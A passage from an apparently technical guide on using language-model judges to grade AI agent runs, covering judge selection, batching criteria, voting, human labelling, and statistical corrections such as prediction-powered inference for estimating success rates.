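Models also differ in which errors they make. Rosset and colleagues gave several models the same rubrics and the same 140 runs. GPT-5.2 passed none of the bad runs but rejected 28% of the good ones, while GPT-5.1 passed 12% of the bad runs and rejected 14% of the good ones. GPT-5.1 had the higher kappa (0.74 versus 0.68) and would be better for estimating an agent's success rate, but GPT-5.2 would be safer for choosing runs to train on.

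Newer or more expensive models are not always better judges. In Dücker and colleagues' banking test, GPT-5.4-Mini scored an F1 of 0.883 for $14.00, while the newer GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.849 for $19.83. The cheapest model they tried, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored only 0.719, so there is a limit to how much an evaluator can save without getting a worse judge.

If possible, the judge should not be the model that powers the agent. *WebVoyager* had three models judge agents built on those same models. Claude 3 Opus ranked its own agent first, with a success rate of 61.6%, while the other two judges ranked that agent last. Xue and colleagues expect less of this bias when the judge mainly examines screenshots, since no model wrote them. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

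### Criteria per call and repeated votes

Grading several criteria in one call saves money because the judge reads the evidence only once. On RuVerBench, however, all six models tested were less accurate on the coding items when they graded four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 points. On research reports, which are about a seventh as long, the changes in accuracy were small and went in both directions.

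Gandalf seems to contradict this result because its standard setup grades about 51 criteria in one session. The table shows Gandalf's banking results with Gemini 3 Flash.

| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| About 51 | 0.862 | $10.16 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Increasing the batch from 4 criteria to 51 lowered F1 by less than 0.01 and cut the cost by 86%. Accuracy probably held up because Gandalf can take many steps within a session, whereas a RuVerBench judge receives one long transcript in a single call and has to give all its verdicts in one response. Gandalf can open a spreadsheet for one criterion, run a calculation for the next and return to the spreadsheet later. A larger batch also spreads the work of opening the files over more criteria.

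The studies also used different models and different kinds of criteria, and neither tested this explanation directly. Dücker and colleagues did not try one criterion per session. Until someone does, a reasonable rule is to use one criterion per call when the judge reads a long fixed transcript, and to start with about 16 criteria per session when it can look things up.

With voting, the judge grades the same criterion several times and the majority verdict counts. On RuVerBench, three to five votes captured most of the gain, which was larger for coding than for research reports. Voting reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones. If a judge is right about a criterion 80% of the time, the majority of three independent votes is right 90% of the time, and the majority of five is right 94% of the time. But if the judge misunderstands the criterion and is right only 30% of the time, three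 votes lower this to 22% and five to 16%.

The evaluator can save money by repeating only part of the judging. The Universal Verifier can repeat its final scoring, side-effect check and outcome verdict, then take the median process score and the majority outcome. It doesn't select the screenshots again, so if the first selection left out the only screenshot of the stock notice, every repeat will lack it too.

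Votes from different models might correct some of the consistent errors. On RuVerBench's coding items, the mistakes of the three strongest judges overlapped by only 20.6% on average. That is still more than the roughly 7% expected if two judges erred independently on 13% of items, so some items are hard for all of them. The study tested repeated votes by one model, not mixed panels, so the evaluator would need to check the benefit on labelled runs.

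### Choosing a set-up

The table gives starting points for common cases, based on these results. The numbers of criteria and votes come from particular benchmarks, so it is worth trying a smaller and a larger value of each on a few dozen labelled runs.

| What the judge has to grade | Evidence to provide | How to run the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A web run of up to about 15 steps | All screenshots, the actions and the final message | Tell the judge to treat the message as claims to check |
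| A longer web run | The actions, the final message and up to five screenshots per criterion | Use a small model to choose the screenshots and a stronger one to grade |
| An answer to a question | The final message and the pages that it relies on | Fail any claim without support |
| Whether code works | The repository, with permission to run code in a copy | Start with about 16 criteria per session |
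| How a software agent worked | The complete log, in order | One criterion per call |
| Spreadsheets, slides and documents | The original files | Start with about 16 criteria per session; use larger batches if cost matters more |
| A web application | The source code and the running application | Record a test that the judge could not complete as "cannot tell" |
| Messages, bookings and other outside actions | Read-only access to the service, or the results of the agent's tool calls | Do not rely on text extracted from files |
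| Runs that will train an agent | The same evidence as above | Choose the model with the fewest false passes |
| Criteria on which verdicts vary between passes | The same evidence each time | Take three votes, or five if the gain justifies the cost |
| Criteria that the judge repeatedly gets wrong | Check first whether the evidence is missing | Change the evidence, the wording or the model; more votes will not help |

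## Checking the judge against people

A judge with a clear rubric, the right evidence and a capable model can still disagree with the people it stands in for. To measure this, an evaluator has people label a sample of runs and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The judge will look better than it is if the labellers have already read its verdicts, or if the evaluator tuned it on the same runs.

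### Collecting the labels

The procedure has six steps:

1. Sample runs from every agent the judge will grade, from easy and hard tasks, and from likely successes and likely failures.
2. Give the labellers the rubric, the judge's instructions and at least the evidence the judge receives.
3. Have two people label each run independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels.
4. Have a third person settle the disagreements and record what caused them.
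5. Tune the judge on some of the tasks and keep the rest for a final test.
6. Report the results for each criterion and for whole runs.

A random sample may contain few failed runs, which are the only ones a judge can falsely pass. An evaluator can use the judge's verdicts to sample more of the likely failures, but then has to weight the results. Suppose the judge passed 800 of 1,000 runs and failed 200, and people label 50 runs from each group. They judge that 5 of the 50 passes and 40 of the 50 fails were failures. Without weighting, the false-pass rate is 5 / 45, or 11%. But each labelled pass represents 16 runs and each labelled fail represents 4, so the full set contains about 80 false passes and 160 correct fails. The estimated false-pass rate is therefore 80 / 240, or 33%.

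If the judge sees only part of the evidence, people should usually see the whole run. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents that have to use a person's browsing history. Its judge uses only the final page to decide whether the agent completed the task, but also uses the agent's reasoning to decide whether it applied the user's preferences. Labellers who saw only the final page could check how well the judge reads it, but they couldn't discover that an earlier page contradicts it. *PERSONATRAIL* also requires the agent to visit the right websites, but a script checks this, so people don't need to label it.

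The record of disagreements helps show whether to fix a label or the rubric. Suppose two people label a run of the rice errand and only one passes it. If the other noticed a screenshot showing that the bag contains lentils, the adjudicator can correct the label. If both saw a 2-pound bag and disagreed about whether it was close enough to 1 kg, the rubric is unclear. The evaluator should then add a rule and have people relabel every run it affects.

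The evaluator should split the sample by task, because runs on the same task share a rubric and often a mistake. The final test also guards against luck. Rosset and colleagues let an automated research agent revise their judge's prompts and code, and it kept one revision partly because kappa had risen. When it measured the same version again, kappa was 0.64, the bottom of the range for identical prompts, and according to the log the earlier result was lucky. If an evaluator tries thirty versions and reports the best score on the tuning runs, luck will probably have inflated that score too. Rosset and colleagues also had a second agent check that the first had not copied labelled examples into the prompts, which is a different kind of overfitting.

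### When people see the judge's verdict

Rosset and colleagues' CUAVerifierBench shows how much labels can change when people see the judge's output. It includes 106 runs by Fara-7B on live websites, each labelled by at least two outside annotators. The annotators first practised on 10 runs with known answers. They then labelled the 106 runs blind, seeing the task, the agent's run and the judge's rubric but not its scores. Finally, they saw the judge's verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed.

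| | Blind | After seeing the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: judge and people, kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Outcome: judge's false-fail rate | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Outcome: judge's false-pass rate | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Outcome: two people, kappa | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Process: judge and people, kappa | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Process: two people, kappa | 0.45 | 0.40 |

(The 0.58 in the earlier comparison of three judges is an average over three passes of the judge, using the later labels.)

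The annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, or 16.6%. In 31 of these cases, they switched from pass to fail, matching the judge. Only one change moved away from the judge's verdict. For process, 24 of 25 changes moved toward the judge.

The judge may have found errors that people had missed. One annotator's feedback describes cases that anyone could check against the screenshots. In one, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, which impressed the annotator, but it chose a car that wasn't the cheapest in the results. In another, the agent listed the services at a UPS pick-up point, but none of them appeared in any screenshot. The annotator had accepted the list because it sounded like what UPS normally offers.

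The judge's arguments may also have swayed the annotators, who had to agree or disagree with them instead of labelling each run afresh. A detailed argument can persuade people even when it is wrong. If the judge's reasons had settled the hard cases, the annotators should have agreed much more with one another. Their agreement on the outcome rose only from 79.6% to 82.5%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell slightly. The published figures imply that annotators passed about 39% of runs before seeing the judge's arguments and 25% after, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

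Both explanations are probably true for some runs. The study can't separate them, because nobody received a deliberately wrong verdict and no group rechecked the runs without the judge's help. The blind kappa of 0.39 is the better measure of how much the judge agrees with independent people, although it penalizes the judge for flagging errors that the people missed.

An evaluator can still use the judge's findings to improve the human labels. When the judge and the label disagree about a run, an adjudicator could read an unsigned argument for each verdict and check both against the evidence. Someone should also recheck a sample of the runs where the two agree. If people review only the disagreements, measured agreement can rise but not fall, and the mistakes that people share with the judge remain in the labels.

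### Agreement between people as a benchmark

A judge can't match people perfectly if they disagree with one another, so human agreement is the natural benchmark for a judge's score. The judge's score and the human figure are comparable only if they measure the same kind of agreement. Suppose three people each label 85% of runs correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of runs. Their majority vote is right on 94%, and a fourth person of the same ability would match it on 81%. A judge that matches the majority on 78% of runs is therefore worse than a person, even though its score is higher than the 74.5% agreement between two people.

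Rosset and colleagues conclude that their judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. For outcomes, this is true only of the labels people gave after seeing the judge's verdict. On the blind labels, the judge's kappa with people was well below the kappa between two people. For process, the claim also holds on the blind labels, where the judge's kappa with people was 0.43, and kappa between people was 0.45 for their direct verdicts and 0.36 for scores of 0.8 or more. The judge's process scores also correlated with individual people's scores about as well as two people's scores correlated with each other (0.61 and 0.62). But the annotators scored process on the judge's own rubric, which probably made agreement easier.

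Matching human graders is a low bar if they rarely agree with each other. In that case, rewriting the criteria as narrower questions, like those in *OSWorld-Pro*, may be more useful than continuing to tune the judge.

Even settled human labels can be wrong by another standard. An expert on Rosset and colleagues' team re-examined 30 runs, sampled at random from those that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and that had ended within their step limit. The expert rejected 8 of them. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. With so few runs, the true share of disputed passes could be from about 14% to 44%. The audit relied on one person and the team's own definition of success, and it didn't check for runs that the annotators had wrongly failed.

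If the expert was right about all 30 runs, a perfect judge would reject the same 8, and its measured recall on this sample would be only 73%. A more lenient judge would be scored as correct for passing them. Small differences between judges on AgentRewardBench may therefore reflect how closely each judge's standard matches the annotators'.

### Calibrating the people, then the judge

For *Trace2Eval*, Shi and colleagues settled the human standard before they tuned the judge:

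1. Two people with software experience scored the artifacts and gave reasons, and the team revised the human anchors until the two largely agreed.
2. A third person read both sets of scores and reasons, inspected the artifact and set the reference score.
3. The judge scored the artifacts with the human anchors, but its scores did not match the reference well enough.
4. Over several rounds, the team revised the judge's anchors and left the dimensions, weights and reference scores unchanged.

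The judge's anchors ended up more detailed than the human ones. They specify what evidence to inspect, how serious a defect must be to lower the grade, and which dimension the defect belongs to. Experienced people could work out much of this themselves. Keeping the reference scores fixed matters because otherwise agreement could rise just because the human standard moved closer to the judge's.

The study's main figure measures agreement on usability, where any grade above 0 counts as usable. The judge agreed with the reference on 93.0% of grades, and people agreed with the reference on 92.9%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the judge can partly replace human assessment. But high agreement is easy to reach if few artifacts deserve a 0, and the agents' average totals in the main experiment, before any revision, were between 77 and 92 out of 100. If the calibration artifacts were of similar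 quality, a judge that never gave a 0 might have agreed with the reference almost as often.

Agreement on the exact grade was much weaker. The table gives kappas for 56 artifacts.

| Dimension | Two people | Judge and one person | One person and reference | Judge and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement implementation | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Code execution | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
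| Data authenticity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Readability | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Robustness | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Time and space complexity | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| Repair cost | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Architecture and technical choice | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Interface and interaction | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Information presentation | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
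| Feature richness | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Weighted mean | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The first two columns give the fairest comparison, because the person who set the reference had read the two people's scores but not the judge's. In those columns, the judge came close to a person on architecture and data authenticity but was far behind on requirement implementation and code execution, which together make up 42.5% of the total score.

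The judge's apparent advantage on feature richness is misleading. The two annotators' scores averaged 0.70 below the reference on a 0 to 2 scale, so the adjudicator evidently applied a more generous standard than either of them. The judge matched that standard slightly better than they did, but neither kappa is good. An evaluator who finds a gap like this should ask the adjudicator to explain it before tuning the judge to the reference.

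Some of the kappas near zero exaggerate the disagreement. On readability, every grade from the judge and the two people was within one point of the reference. Kappa can be low when nearly all the grades are the same. Suppose two graders each give a 1 to three of the 56 artifacts and a 2 to the rest, but choose different artifacts for the 1s. They agree on 50 of the 56, or 89%, but the agreement expected by chance is 90%, so their kappa is −0.06. It is still fair to conclude that such grades can't identify the less readable artifacts.

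The judge's average grade was only 0.02 above the reference, so its mistakes largely cancelled out across dimensions. It may be useful for comparing averages over many artifacts even though it is unreliable on any one of them. The judge may be less accurate on new work, because the team appears to have tuned it on these same 56 artifacts.

### Where developers and models differ

A judge's mistakes can also follow a pattern, such as consistently valuing one quality more than people do. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in 13 judge models. They collected about 500 choices that developers had made between two AI-written answers in each of three settings: code completion in an editor, edits to selected code, and chat. Each judge chose between the same answers, given the same context.

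Judges often changed their choice when the two answers swapped places. Among the pairs on which a judge was consistent, the best judge matched the developer on 68% of completions, 67% of chat answers and 56% of edits, where guessing would match 50%. The majority choice of other people in the study matched the original developer's on 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits. These human figures come from only 30 examples per setting, so each could be off by 13 to 17 percentage points. It is therefore unclear whether people outperform the best judge in chat.

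To find out what drove the choices, Mittal and colleagues had a model mark which answer in each pair was better on qualities such as clarity and error handling. They then fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and a separate one to each judge's choices. Comparing a quality's weight in a judge's regression with its weight in the developers' regression shows whether the judge values that quality more or less than developers do. The difference was significant for eight qualities.

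For completions, judges gave too much weight to whether the code's logic worked and too little to whether the code was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued details specific to the user's problem. In one example, two completions calculated how long a stock price had been at or below its current level. One wrote out the first day's value separately, and the other handled every day in the same loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges that were consistent on this pair chose the shorter one.

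This evidence has limits for agent evaluation. The answers were short pieces of code, not agent runs, and the general-purpose judges date from 2025 or earlier. A model marked the qualities, so its mistakes affect the estimated weights. Developers may also have preferred code that was easier to read but less correct.

The study strengthens the case for having code combine separate grades, because a judge that gives one overall verdict applies weights that nobody chose. It also shows that the choice of labellers matters. Maintainers can judge better than the evaluation team whether a new date parser fits their project. With a few hundred labelled runs, an evaluator could repeat the regression using the rubric's own criteria and check whether the judge's overall verdicts depend on the same criteria as people's verdicts do.

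### Accuracy, error rates and levels of reporting

F1 can overstate a judge's quality even more than accuracy does. If people find that 66.3% of criteria are met, a judge that always answers "met" is 66.3% accurate and has an F1 of 0.80 for met criteria, but its balanced accuracy is 0.50 and its kappa is 0.

The two error rates also show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that have to act on information in users' images. Three experts labelled the same 100 runs, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.78. The judge matched their majority vote on 86 runs, for a kappa of 0.71. It passed only 2 of the 56 runs that the experts failed, but the published figures imply that it failed 12 of the 44 that they passed. Overall, it passed 34% of the runs, compared with the experts' 44%.

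Ma and colleagues therefore treat their published success rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable on average, but if the judge wrongly fails one agent less often than the others, that agent gains an unfair advantage in the ranking. They also rescored every run with two judges from other companies, and the rankings barely changed (rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99). This makes bias toward one company's models less likely, but it doesn't rule out errors that all three judges share.

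Criterion-level and run-level results can differ too. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tests phone agents that have to infer a user's preferences or ask about them. On 100 labelled runs, its judge agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and on task success in 97.0% of runs (kappa 0.94). Tasks have about five criteria on average, so the judge was probably wrong on about 20 criteria but only 3 whole runs. A mistake on one criterion doesn't change a run's result if the run fails another. Someone using the verdicts to find an agent's weaknesses needs the agreement rate for each criterion.

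The high agreement in *iPrefBench* also depends on the questions. The judge has the restaurant, time and party size that the user wanted, and only has to check whether the agent booked them. A similar kappa would be much harder to reach if the question were whether a patch is easy to maintain.

### How many runs to label

Around 100 labelled runs is typical of these studies. That is enough to expose a bad judge, but not enough to measure a good one precisely. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n runs is:

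margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 0.86 on 100 runs, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 100) = 0.07, or about 7 percentage points. The margin for a false-pass rate is wider because the rate is calculated only from the failed runs. If 40 of the 100 runs are failures and the judge passes 8 of them, the rate is 0.20 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 40) = 0.12. The true rate could be as low as 8% or as high as 32%, which would lead to very different decisions about training an agent on the runs the judge passes.

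The table applies this to the published results, using a version of the formula that works better for proportions near 0 or 1.

| Result | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: agreement on whole runs | 86 of 100 | 78% to 91% |
| Ma and colleagues: false-pass rate | 2 of 56 | 1% to 12% |
| Ma and colleagues: false-fail rate | 12 of 44 | 16% to 42% |
| Ning and colleagues: agreement on whole runs | 97 of 100 | 92% to 99% |

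Kappa is even less certain. The margin of error for Ma and colleagues' judge is about 0.14, so its true kappa, estimated at 0.71, could easily be as high as the 0.78 between people.

Estimating the false-pass rate more precisely requires many more runs, especially if failures are rare. The next table assumes a rate of about 0.20 and a random sample.

| Margin on the false-pass rate | Failures needed | Runs to label if 40% fail | Runs to label if 10% fail |
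|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 40 | 100 | 400 |
| 10 points | 62 | 155 | 620 |
| 5 points | 246 | 615 | 2,460 |

If two labellers each spend half an hour per run, labelling 155 runs takes 155 hours, not counting the time to settle disagreements. These figures also assume that the runs are independent. Ten runs on the same task may all contain the same mistake, so the evaluator learns less from them than from ten runs on different tasks. The same is true of five criteria graded on one run. The evaluator can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole tasks to calculate the interval.

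Results for a single criterion are the least certain. If one run in ten fails a criterion, 100 runs contain only 10 failures, and one more false pass raises the false-pass rate by 10 points. The evaluator can add failures by altering good runs. For the date parser, the evaluator could change the log so that the agent copies an expected date from the parser's output. Altered runs may be easier to judge than natural failures, so their results belong in a separate table.

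A small accuracy gain from one version of a judge to another may be due to chance, even when both grade the same runs. Suppose that on 100 labelled runs, a new prompt corrects 9 verdicts but gets 3 wrong that the old prompt got right. Accuracy rises by 6 points, but if the two prompts were equally good, 12 changed verdicts would split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time. The evaluator should test the new prompt on more runs before concluding that it is better.

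Scripts already check the two must-haves in the date-parser rubric, so people only need to label the other three criteria.

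## Correcting and reporting scores from an imperfect judge

In the invented sample of 200 labelled runs, people passed 120 and the judge passed 124, with 16 false passes and 12 false fails. The judge now grades 1,000 further runs by the same agent and passes 62% of them. That figure includes bad runs that the judge passed and leaves out good runs that it failed, so it equals the agent's success rate only if the two errors happen to cancel. Grading more runs gives a more precise estimate of the judge's pass rate but doesn't correct these errors.

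High agreement with people doesn't rule out a large bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of runs, its reported success rate can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. The judge in the example agrees with people on 86% of runs, so its rate could be off by up to 14 points, but it is off by only 2 because its false passes and false fails nearly balance. They may not balance for another agent. Because the errors can go in opposite directions for two agents, 86% agreement on each guarantees the right order only when their true success rates differ by more than 28 points.

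### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

The judge's passes come from two sources, which are the good runs it passes and the bad runs it passes. If θ is the true success rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the judge's pass rate p is on average:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the example judge, q₁ is 0.90 and q₀ is 0.80, so the corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges.

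The size and direction of the bias depend on how good the agent is, even if the judge's error rates never change.

| True success rate | Rate this judge reports |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 40% | 48% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 90% | 83% |

This judge overstates true success rates below 67%, or (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁), and understates those above. It also shrinks every difference between success rates to 70% of its true size, so an agent that improves by 10 points appears to improve by 7. The 0.70 is Youden's J, q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is also the denominator of the correction. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

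### Comparing two agents

Suppose the judge passes 66% of a second agent's runs, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. The second agent's corrected rate is then 0.46 / 0.70, or about 0.66, so correction widens its lead over the first agent from 4 points to nearly 6.

But the specificity of 0.80 comes from the first agent's failures. If the second agent writes more convincing closing messages, the judge may pass 30% of its bad runs instead of 20%. With a specificity of 0.70, the corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60, and the lead disappears.

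In general, if the specificity is d lower than the evaluator assumed, the corrected rate is too high by (1 − θ) × d / J, where J is the assumed value. Here that is 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.70, or 5.7 points. With a weaker judge (J = 0.30), the same mistake would add 13 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case in which two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models increased this false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, too low to justify relying on its verdicts.

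The mathematics questions are a more useful warning because the judge's error rates looked similar for the two models. J was 0.40 for one and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could have been due to chance. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. So finding no significant difference between error rates isn't enough to justify sharing them. With 80 failed runs per agent, two specificities have to differ by about 13 points before the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, so a test would probably miss the 10-point difference that erased the second agent's lead.

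Web agents show signs of the same problem. In the AgentRewardBench results, experts put GPT-4o 9.0 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but the GPT-4o judge put it only 3.6 points ahead. If the judge had the same error rates on both agents, as calculated from its reported overall precision and recall, the lead would shrink only to about 6.3 points. The further drop may be due to chance, or to the judge being more lenient toward Qwen2.5-VL's runs. Evaluators should measure the judge's errors separately for each agent they compare, using labels on that agent's own runs.

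### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference corrects the rate without sensitivity or specificity. It treats the judge's verdict as a prediction of the human label, measures the average error of these predictions on the labelled runs, and subtracts it:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the further runs − average of (judge − human) on the labelled runs

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the judge's error is +1 on each false pass, −1 on each false fail, and 0 on every other run. The average error over the 200 labelled runs is (16 − 12) / 200 = 0.02, so the corrected pass rate is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60. If the labelled runs are a random sample, this average is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average error on the remaining runs, whatever causes the mistakes.

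The judge passes 62% of both sets of runs, so both corrections give 60%, the same as the human labels alone. If the judge had passed 65% of the 1,000 runs, prediction-powered inference would give 63%, the correction by sensitivity and specificity would give 64%, and the human labels alone would still give 60%.

The margin of error has two sources, which are the n further runs and the m labelled ones:

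variance = p × (1 − p) / n + variance of (judge − human) / m

The judge was wrong on 28 of the 200 labelled runs, so the variance of its error is 28/200 − 0.02² = 0.1396. The total variance is 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.1396 / 200 = 0.00024 + 0.00070, or about 0.00093. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √0.00093 = 0.060, or 6.0 points. The margin for the 200 human labels alone is 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.068, or 6.8 points.

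A thousand judged runs therefore reduce the variance about as much as 57 extra human labels would. The gain is modest because three quarters of the remaining variance comes from the 200 labelled runs. More judge verdicts can't reduce that part, since measuring how often the judge is wrong requires human labels.

A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts a weight λ:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on further runs − judge's rate on labelled runs)

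Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight is higher when the verdicts correlate more closely with the labels. Here it is 0.59, which reduces the margin to 5.2 points. The table gives the margin for each method, including the margin if the judge graded an unlimited number of runs.

| Method | Estimate | Margin, 1,000 judged runs | Margin, unlimited judged runs |
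|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 62% | 3.0 points | 0 |
| 200 human labels alone | 60% | 6.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 60% | 8.0 points | 6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 6.0 points | 5.2 points |
| PPI++ | 60% | 5.2 points | 4.8 points |

The raw judge has the smallest margin because that margin covers only the luck of which runs it graded. It leaves out the bias.

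### When the judge saves labelling

Correcting a judge's scores for its sensitivity and specificity can give a less precise estimate of the success rate than the human labels alone. The correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, and ignores the share of labelled runs that people passed, which also estimates the success rate. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal needs at least 85% on both for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the labels alone, even with unlimited judged runs. At 90% on both, the corrected estimate is more precise only if the true success rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

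*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity, unless the judge is perfect. For pass/fail verdicts, a well-tuned PPI++ has the smallest variance any standard estimator can achieve from the same data.

They also tested the methods on three datasets of human preferences between chatbots, with about 41 to 49 labels each. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the plain method, and 76 to 96 with sensitivity and specificity. By the usual formula, the labels alone would have given intervals 23 to 26 points wide, so even PPI++ did not narrow them. These judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

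The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all runs))

For the example, ρ² is 0.50, and 200 / (1 − 0.50 × 1,000 / 1,200) is about 340.

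The paper introduces evalstats, an open-source Python package that applies these corrections. Based on simulations, it recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which the human labels are about as informative as 1.5 times as many would be without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge is too weak to be worth using. For pass/fail verdicts, these thresholds correspond roughly to kappas of 0.6 and 0.4. Whether a judge meets them can depend on which human labels are used. The Universal Verifier falls just short of 0.4 on blind labels but exceeds 0.6 on the later labels.

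The same judge also becomes less useful as agents improve. If the true success rate rises from 60% to 90% while sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.90 and 0.80, ρ² falls from 0.50 to 0.31. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

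Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, which means 30 for each agent in a comparison. The package reports no corrected statistics below 15. Thirty labels are enough for the method to work properly, but not for a precise estimate. With 30 labels and 1,000 further judged runs, the PPI++ margin in the example would be about 13 points, compared with 18 for the labels alone.

In a small sample, the judge can also match every label by luck. If it agrees with all 30 labels, the formula treats it as error-free. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up labelled runs per condition, one false pass and one false fail, and disclosing the addition.

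### Estimating the difference directly

Correcting each agent's success rate separately can still give a poor estimate of one agent's lead over another. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 tasks from AgentRewardBench, with separate judge error rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows how far, in percentage points, each estimate was from the success rate under the benchmark's own rules.

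| Estimate | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's success rate | −6.5 | −1.5 |
| Claude's success rate | −5.8 | +5.4 |
| Claude's lead | +0.7 | +6.9 |

Both success rates became more accurate, but the lead became much less accurate because the original errors had nearly cancelled and the remaining ones had opposite signs. In other settings in the study, all three measures became more accurate, so this is a risk rather than the usual result.

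A better approach is to label both agents' runs on the same randomly chosen tasks and apply the PPI++ formula to the difference in their scores. Suppose that on 50 labelled tasks, people put the second agent 6 points ahead and the judge puts it 10 points ahead. Across all 1,000 tasks, the judge puts it only 4 points ahead, so the sample probably contains too many tasks that suit the second agent. With a weight of 0.5, the estimated lead is 6 + 0.5 × (4 − 10) = 3 points. If the judge favours one agent by the same amount on every task, that bias cancels because it appears in both the 4 and the 10.

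With 50 labelled pairs and the expert labels as the reference, this method reduced the mean squared error by 17% to 37% compared with using the labels alone. It identified the better agent in 48% to 62% of repeated samples, up from 41% with the labels alone. Claude's true lead was 10.7 points, so even a large lead often went undetected with 100 labelled runs. Confirming a 3-point improvement will take many more labelled runs.

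The correction can also reveal an improvement that the judge missed. In a synthetic example, Arawjo compared two versions of a writing assistant using a judge that favoured long answers. One version wrote more plainly and briefly, and its true score was 1.5 points higher on a 25-point scale, but the judge scored it 0.08 points lower. With 15 labels per version, the corrected estimate put it 1.43 points ahead (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The judge's scores had agreed well with the human scores overall, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

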